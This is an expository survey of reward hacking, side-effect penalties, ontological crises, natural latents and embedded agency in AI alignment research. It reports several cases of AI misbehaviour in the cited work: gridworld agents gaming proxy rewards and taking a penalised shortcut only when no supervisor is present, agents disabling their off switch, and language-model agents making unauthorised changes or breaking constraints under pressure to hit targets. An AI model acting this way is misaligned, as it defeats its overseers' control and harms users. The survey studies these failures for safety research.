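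Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. The contract has implied terms, and if she ignores them she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. Implied terms protect her too, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out. A robot with the same contract as its reward function has only the written terms, so it knocks the vase over.

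Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms outside the reward function. They want researchers to build systems that can work out, as the worker does, what the people around them would accept. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because what people accept depends on the situation. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. But the threat of sanctions also gives the worker a reason to act on what she knows.

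### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for a proxy that can never mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

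A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. The parcel robot's two rewards, with and without a penalty of 5 for the vase, are hackable because they rank the direct route and the detour in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers are the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

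| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy |

The proxy in the first row can safely omit the kitchen only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

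This happens in every environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent can use any policy that chooses actions at random from the current state, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights, called *visit counts*, depend on how often it takes each action in each state. If a policy gives every action some chance, small adjustments to it can move the visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions, as vectors of length 1, in which the two returns rise fastest, and move the visit counts slightly in the direction $d = u_1 - u_2$. Then

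$$u_1 \cdot d = 1 - u_1 \cdot u_2 \quad\text{and}\quad u_2 \cdot d = u_1 \cdot u_2 - 1.$$

If $u_1 = u_2$, the two functions rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so the move raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with little randomness, doesn't prevent this, because those sets still leave room for small moves in every direction.

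Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward function that distinguishes them must rank them either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in their model of the environment, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets.

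Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. A proxy reward counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise it while lowering the true reward, even if training would never make that switch. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it ranks washing the dishes above solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Weaker guarantees can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. So if the optimal policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy, it does at least as well on the true reward.

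### Early tests in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments built at DeepMind, none larger than 10 × 10 cells. Each has a reward that the agent receives and a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In one environment, a box stands between the agent and a goal. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer path leaves the box where it can be moved back. The performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall, penalties that the reward leaves out.

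In another environment, a boat is supposed to race around a track and gets a reward of 3 each time it enters a marked tile in the clockwise direction. It can get just as much reward by moving back and forth over one marked tile. A potential-based reward would prevent this, because the boat would lose on the way back what it had gained on the way forward.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. In the box and boat environments, both algorithms earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden function. The same happened in two other environments. In one, taking a shortcut carried a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor was present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was absent. In the other, the agent could interfere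 with its own view of the task.

Leike and colleagues had expected these failures because neither algorithm had any information about the hidden function. They contrast these failures with those in a test where the reward was correct but the layout changed after training. In that test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, often because the agent ran straight into lava. Failing this way loses the agent reward, so it has an incentive to do better. But further training on the same reward won't correct an agent that pushes the box into a corner, because it loses no reward by doing so.

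*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found something similar in larger and more complex grids. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but later improvements in performance didn't make the agents any safer.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Agents built on language models get their instructions in words and have learned a great deal from human text about what people find acceptable, so they might fill the gaps in an instruction as the worker with the boxes does. Recent experiments suggest that they often do, but not reliably.

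*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on 201 office tasks in which the agent uses tools that change stored data. A fixed program checks whether each run reached the user's goal and whether the agent changed anything it had no authority to change. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. A test of success alone would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Unauthorised changes were most common when the request was ambiguous, which suggests that some came from misunderstanding. But they still occurred in 8.4% of runs on average when the request was clear and the trap lay in the task's structure. They were also more frequent when the task involved linked data or several connected tools.

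*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents under pressure to reach a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one version that directly demands the outcome and another that only rewards good figures and leaves the agent to decide how to get them. The 12 models violated the constraints at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, with most at 25% or more.

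Some models later judged their own actions in these scenarios to be unethical, so a model that can recognise a norm, at least when asked about it afterwards, won't necessarily follow it when its instructions omit it. The model with no violations shows that breaches under this kind of pressure aren't inevitable. Both benchmarks use situations chosen because an agent is likely to go wrong in them, so their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also can't show whether an agent caused damage by pursuing its target too hard or by being careless.

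### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything of value might instead penalise the agent for changing the world more than it needs to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $d$ measures how far the new state is from a *baseline* state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by walking through a vase but not the large reward for an omelette, which requires broken eggs.

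Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In the simplest version it is the highest probability of ever getting there.

Suppose the parcel robot's house has 10 positions and one vase, which is either intact or broken, making 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20, since it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only 10, so breaking it puts half the states (10/20) out of reach. If the robot is penalised once, by β times this fraction, the direct route scores −4 − β/2 and the detour scores −6, so the robot takes the detour when β is above 4. The designer doesn't have to mention vases in the reward, but the states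 must still include whether the vase is broken.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but the penalty levels off quickly. Breaking $n$ vases leaves a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the states within reach, so the penalty is ½ for one vase, ¾ for two and just under 1 for a hundred. Breaking a paper cup that the agent can't repair also gets the same penalty as breaking an antique vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but the weights would have to encode the values that the reward left out.

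*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_n$. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, change the reward to

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on the auxiliary reward $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The idea is that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many unrelated goals, such as breaking expensive equipment, probably also affects its ability to pursue the right one.

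The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the designers were about to switch the agent off, hiding from them would make it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. In one experiment, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's situation with what would have happened had it never acted. Agents disabled their off switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

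Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grids, normally with 30 random auxiliary rewards. The agent could complete the tasks while avoiding side effects that nobody had described to it, even with as few as five auxiliary rewards. But the version that learned without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test. In this test, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, so comparing disabling with waiting one step ahead shows almost no difference. If the discount factor is 0.996 and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once carries a penalty of only 1 before scaling, even though staying on is worth 250 more than being shut down. Looking several steps ahead with a model can solve this problem.

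### Compared with what?

Any such penalty needs a baseline, and three are common. The agent can compare the present state with the starting state, the state that would exist if it had never acted, or the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues call the third *stepwise inaction*. They tested all three in small grids and scaled the results so that 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach a state.

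| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a diner's sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Save a vase from a conveyor belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Don't push a box into a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the tests, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it, since eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken in that baseline. In *SafeLife*, agents with a starting-state penalty also performed much worse in levels with random changes, because the penalty also counted changes they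 hadn't caused.

Turner and colleagues note that each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit what people want. The starting state is the right baseline if people have already arranged things as they like them. "Never acted" is right if things would turn out well without the agent. Stepwise inaction is right if people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. None of these assumptions always holds, so the designer has to know something about what people want in the situation to choose a baseline, and the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

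The same difficulty affects attempts to use these penalties in larger settings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with fragile green patterns that the reward does not count. In one level, an agent without the penalty destroys green cells on its way to the goal, and an agent with it preserves them. But the score for side effects compares the green cells with how they would have developed naturally, and this treats leaving them alone as the best outcome. That is reasonable in SafeLife, because its designers chose the green patterns as the thing to protect, but it would be the wrong measure for a garden full of weeds, where people want some of the plants removed.

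*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to any scoring function and adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent acts, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. People no longer have to guess the right penalty size in advance, but they still have to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

Stepwise inaction did best in the small grids, but Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The penalty compares the agent's actions with that crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they point out that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. A designer would have to specify what a careful driver does by default, and then specify a different default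 for a kitchen robot.

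## What happens to a utility function when the agent's picture of the world changes?

A penalty for broken vases works only while the agent's model contains vases. Designers write a utility function in terms of an *ontology*, the set of objects and variables a model uses to describe the world. An agent that keeps learning may replace its ontology with a better one that lacks those terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. It is a bigger change than the captain's discovery of a new continent, which added an entry to his list without changing what the other entries meant.

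### Diamonds without carbon atoms

The standard example is an agent with vast computing power that must make as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose diamond because the amount of it seems clearly defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

*Ontology identification*, an online article on the same problem, describes a case in which programmers know about atoms but not what they consist of. Their agent represents each carbon atom by a basic token, the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. Experiments then show that the world consists of nuclei, electrons and quantum fields, and the best model no longer contains these tokens.

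Suppose the agent is now 99.9% sure that there are no basic carbon atoms, and its utility function gives every world without them the same value $c$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$EU(a) = 0.999\,c + 0.001\,EU_{\text{atoms}}(a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses entirely by what would happen in the world it considers almost impossible. An agent that can only imagine worlds made of classical atoms ends up in the same position. Its simplest explanation of the quantum experiments is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

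A person would probably decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and treats a general formula for it as an open problem. Rebinding can require new value judgements. Carbon-14 has six protons like ordinary carbon, but two extra neutrons. The old token didn't distinguish the two, so the programmers never decided whether carbon-14 counts, but any new definition must include or exclude it. An agent may also face the problem long before it discovers new physics, for instance when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its computations.

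### Translating between two models

De Blanc proposes a method for small models with a finite number of states. The agent's actions and sensor readings stay the same when the model changes, but the states behind them are different. The method looks for a map $\varphi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, a probability for each state $s'$ of the old one. The utility function $U_0$ then carries over to the new model as

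$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

To choose $\varphi$, he also introduces a second map from the old model to the new one, and looks for a pair of maps that meets two conditions. First, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Second, matching states should lead to similar sensor readings. This is a form of bisimulation that allows for error. A program starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total error until no small change reduces it further.

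De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program stopped at several different maps, depending on where it started. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

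The new middle cell had no clear counterpart. The map gave it a probability of 0.503 of being the old second cell and 0.496 of being the third. This doesn't matter if the goal is to reach the end. But if the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the middle cell would be worth about half as much as success, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

A smaller example shows where such numbers come from. A robot looks after a cat that wears a thermometer. In the robot's old model, the cat is either indoors, with a utility of 1, or outdoors, with a utility of 0. The new model adds a porch. Suppose that both models fit the same record of readings, and that the cat wanders so freely that its current location doesn't help predict where it will be an hour later. Predictions about movement then don't favour one map over another, so the choice of map depends only on the thermometer.

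| Place in the new model | Chance of a "warm" reading | Match in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 90% | indoors | 1 |
| Porch | 70% | ¾ indoors, ¼ outdoors | 0.75 |
| Outdoors | 10% | outdoors | 0 |

Solving $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.7$ gives $p = 0.75$, so the porch matches a 75% chance of indoors and a 25% chance of outdoors. The robot therefore prefers the porch to an even chance of indoors or outdoors. But the owner wants the cat indoors to protect it from cars. The porch is as good as indoors if its door is locked, but it may be no better than outdoors if the door is open to the street. The thermometer readings don't show whether the door is locked. If someone installed a heater that made the thermometer there read "warm" 90% of the time, the porch's utility would rise to 1, but the cat would be no safer.

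The ¾ also doesn't represent uncertainty, because the robot may know exactly where the cat is. The old utility function doesn't specify how much a porch is worth, so that still has to be decided. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Goals that refer to a learned model

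A designer can give the agent a description of what to value and let it find the matching part of whatever model it learns, instead of translating a finished utility function. Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau had argued that many agents whose utility depends on observations would choose to alter their own observations if they could. Hibbard compares utility based on a learned model with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, based on a mental model he has inferred from past observations.

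His agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$. The model has hidden states, and many sequences $z$ of hidden states may be consistent with $h$. The utility of the history is the average over these sequences:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three on/off variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It can also make its sensors show anything it likes. Hibbard proves that the agent won't do this once it has learned the correct model. Its expected utility is the probability that it has guessed the hidden variable correctly. It can keep that probability high only by watching for breaks in the pattern, and false readings would make its guesses worse.

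This argument depends on the agent needing new information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model places no value on further observation. He also offers two worked examples instead of a proof about agents in general.

The method needs some prior knowledge of the environment. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of the model. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based utility function at all. The physical world falls between these cases, so designers must supply specifications, such as names, pictures or descriptions, that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. The specification in the example, "the environment variable that neither sensor shows", works because exactly one variable fits it. If none or several fit, the agent may fail or have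 to keep learning to try to find a match.

When the model changes, the agent can repeat the matching. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, points out that the utility function must take the entire history as input at every time step, because the model depends on all of it. An agent can therefore value the same past events differently as it learns.

*Ontology identification* suggests specifying diamond by its structure. The agent would look for things that each consist of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and that are bonded to four similar things. It could then find carbon even if its new model has no token for carbon. But the specification would miss carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of six. The designers might not want to exclude carbon-14, and they could hardly notice the omission before they knew about neutrons.

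### People's values and the pointers problem

A designer who wants an AI system to serve human values has to match up models of the world that nobody wrote down. People mostly care about *latent variables*, the variables in their model that they infer instead of observing directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They also care about the truth and not just their own estimate, so someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily wants more than to believe it. But a latent variable is part of a person's model and may correspond to nothing outside it, as in Wentworth's example, in *The Pointers Problem*, of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

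An AI system trying to learn what a person values faces a dilemma. If it uses the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own better model, it may have no variable for what the person values. Asking questions doesn't always help. If the system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without it, so the system may learn that they only want mass killings to be hidden. It could ask them to rank its possible actions instead, but people can't foresee all the effects, and some actions might not fit their model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's model. The system also can't learn everything from behaviour, because a person may care about people their choices will never affect.

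Suppose a woman leaves out a saucer of milk every night for a ghost. When the milk is gone in the morning, she concludes that the ghost is content. Her robot has a better model, in which a hedgehog drinks the milk. A translation based on sensor readings would match "the ghost is content" with "the hedgehog has come", since both predict an empty saucer. The robot would then look after the hedgehog. She might be delighted or lose all interest in the saucer, and the robot can't determine which from the two models alone. The right translation depends partly on what she would want on learning the truth.

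### Natural latents

The concept of a tree is more likely than that of a ghost to have a counterpart in a different model of the world. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would notice that examining one tree gives information about others. If different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level variables, many human values may have counterparts in an AI system's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) derives conditions under which such a counterpart must exist.

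An online essay also called *Natural Latents* gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob copies only the green lines and adds random purple ones of his own. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture, and once we know the green lines, neither picture tells us anything more about the other. The green lines therefore meet both parts of the definition. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over observable variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ if it satisfies

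- **Mediation:** the observables are independent given $\Lambda$, so $P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** each observable on its own determines $\Lambda$, so the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, is 0 for every $j$.

In the approximate version, both conditions may fail by a small amount $\varepsilon$. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural over well-separated regions, because each region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature and, given the temperature, the regions' detailed states are nearly independent.

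The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. For two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. Since $\Lambda'$ is a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, it is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. Only a constant is independent of itself, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

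Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable satisfying mediation. If Alice's variable is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known, or he could use $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must be a function of each of these, which is the redundancy condition.

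In a numerical example of the approximate theorem, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in each batch. Unless the coin is close to fair, one batch's result almost always predicts the other's, and the uncertainty that remains about one result once the other is known averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

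A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two witnesses each report correctly 90% of the time whether it did. The event satisfies mediation, but one report still leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so redundancy fails badly. Redundancy would nearly hold with two large groups of witnesses. Physical variety can also be a problem. A stool and an airline seat may have little in common except that one person can sit on each, so "chair" may be less natural than "tree".

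The theorem's assumptions limit its use in an ontological crisis. It covers only the observables about which the old and new models agree, and the question about carbon-14 was not part of the old model. It also guarantees only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, so Bob still has to find out which function. Even the right function may not preserve what Alice cares about. If the woman's belief in a ghost predicted every empty saucer as accurately as the robot's belief in a hedgehog, her variable could be a function of the robot's, but she would still have been wrong about what was drinking the milk.

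### Do learners converge?

Wentworth and Lorell offer informal evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks also appear to contain representations of many human concepts, and engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

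Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that networks' width and depth inflate the usual measurements of convergence. Many similarity scores rise with a network's width, the number of values it uses to represent an item, even when the representations are unrelated. Depth has an effect because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 give 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data produced.

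After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Researchers measure this agreement by listing each item's nearest neighbours in both representations and counting how many the two lists share. With 1,001 items and lists of 10, unrelated representations would share 1% of neighbours on average. Networks for images and for text shared significantly more than that, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

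*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes two questions, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures depend on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure connects all the items in each representation with the network of links that has the smallest total length, then counts the links that the two networks share. With the same correction for chance, agreement on these links generally rose with capability, as it did for neighbours. When links also had to have similar lengths to count, agreement weakened both locally and globally, and the rise with capability flattened. Video and text models showed the same pattern.

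Together, the two studies support the claim that models converge on which things are related, but they give much less support for convergence on how closely those things are related. That could matter for a goal with a threshold, such as "make things at least this similar to a diamond", because two models that agree on a thing's neighbours may still disagree about which things meet the threshold. The evidence is also indirect, since both studies compare whole representations and neither tests whether any particular variable satisfies mediation and redundancy. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data, so the results may not extend to learners with very different experience.

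*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) treats a network's layers as encoding models of the world and looks for a minimal model of the same dynamics. It presents its result as encouraging for convergence. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a critique from June 2026, argues that work on natural latents has too few precisely worked examples and is too vague about how the mathematics applies to real concepts.

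### When the model makes no prediction

An agent doesn't need to translate its utility function when its model changes if the function depends only on its actions and observations, since these stay the same. But such an agent may alter its observations, as Ring and Orseau argued. It also still needs predictions about what it will observe, which some models stop providing.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs make predictions up to a certain point and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. If a hypothesis gives a history $x$ the probability $\nu(x)$, the missing probability is

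$$L(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over everything that could come next. If $\nu(x)$ is 0.5 and the possible continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, 0.1 is missing.

One interpretation is that $L(x)$ is the probability that the agent dies, so designers must assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with death, and suggest treating $L(x)$ as complete ignorance instead. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of $x$, so the agent has a set of probability distributions. It can rank its policies by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives them, which the Choquet integral calculates. A third option is to ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

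The choice can change which action is best. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. The table extends their calculation to the other two interpretations, with 1 and 2 as the only possible rewards.

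| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale the rest | 1 | 2 |

An agent that assumes the worst favours action 2 because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would give nothing, and the value of action 2 would fall back to ⅔. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0.

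Treating missing predictions as death and assuming the worst lead to different choices when rewards are negative. The parcel robot gets −1 per step and scores −4 on its best route. Suppose its model predicts nothing after the first step of some other action. If the robot treats this as death, it expects to lose only 1 point, so the action looks better than delivering the parcel. If it assumes the worst, the action could lose it points forever, so it avoids the action. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this caution is rational in general, since ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They leave open whether a principled way of rescaling the probabilities would be better.

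## What is lost by drawing a line between agent and environment?

AIXI needs a special rule for death because its definition places it outside the world, where nothing can kill it. Most models of agents share this assumption. The agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world affects the agent only through observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game. The game turns button presses into pictures, and nothing on the screen can hurt the player or change how they think. The paper calls such agents *dualistic*, in contrast to embedded agents, which are made of the same kind of parts as their surroundings.

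### AIXI's definition

AIXI is the clearest case of a dualistic agent, because one formula defines it completely. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

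1. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards.
2. Only programs that reproduce the whole history so far still count. Each has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves it.
3. AIXI multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the combined weight of the programs that produce that future.
4. It finds the best last action for every situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

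Suppose only two programs fit a robot's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts 0, pressing it has an expected reward of 0.8.

No computer can run AIXI's calculation exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that AIXI differs in kind from any agent inside the world, not that it is idealised. Every program $q$ receives AIXI's actions as input from outside, so no hypothesis contains the process that chooses them.

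### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the parcel robot's computer stands on a shelf in the house, and the robot can knock the shelf over. AIXI's formula chooses the best action at every step up to $m$ whatever happens, so its plan includes actions after the crash. One of its programs may predict that all rewards after the crash are 0, but the robot can't confirm this from experience before the crash.

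The world can also get information from an agent's hardware. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* reports Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's finding that unpredictable agents may earn more than deterministic ones. If an opponent has read a robot's program, the robot loses every round of rock-paper-scissors if it plays deterministically, but only a third of the rounds if it plays at random.

An embedded agent is made of parts, so it can improve itself, and it then has to trust a future self more capable than it is now. Demski and Garrabrant compare trusting this future self to planning a route through a new city without planning each step. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the same formula chooses all its later actions.

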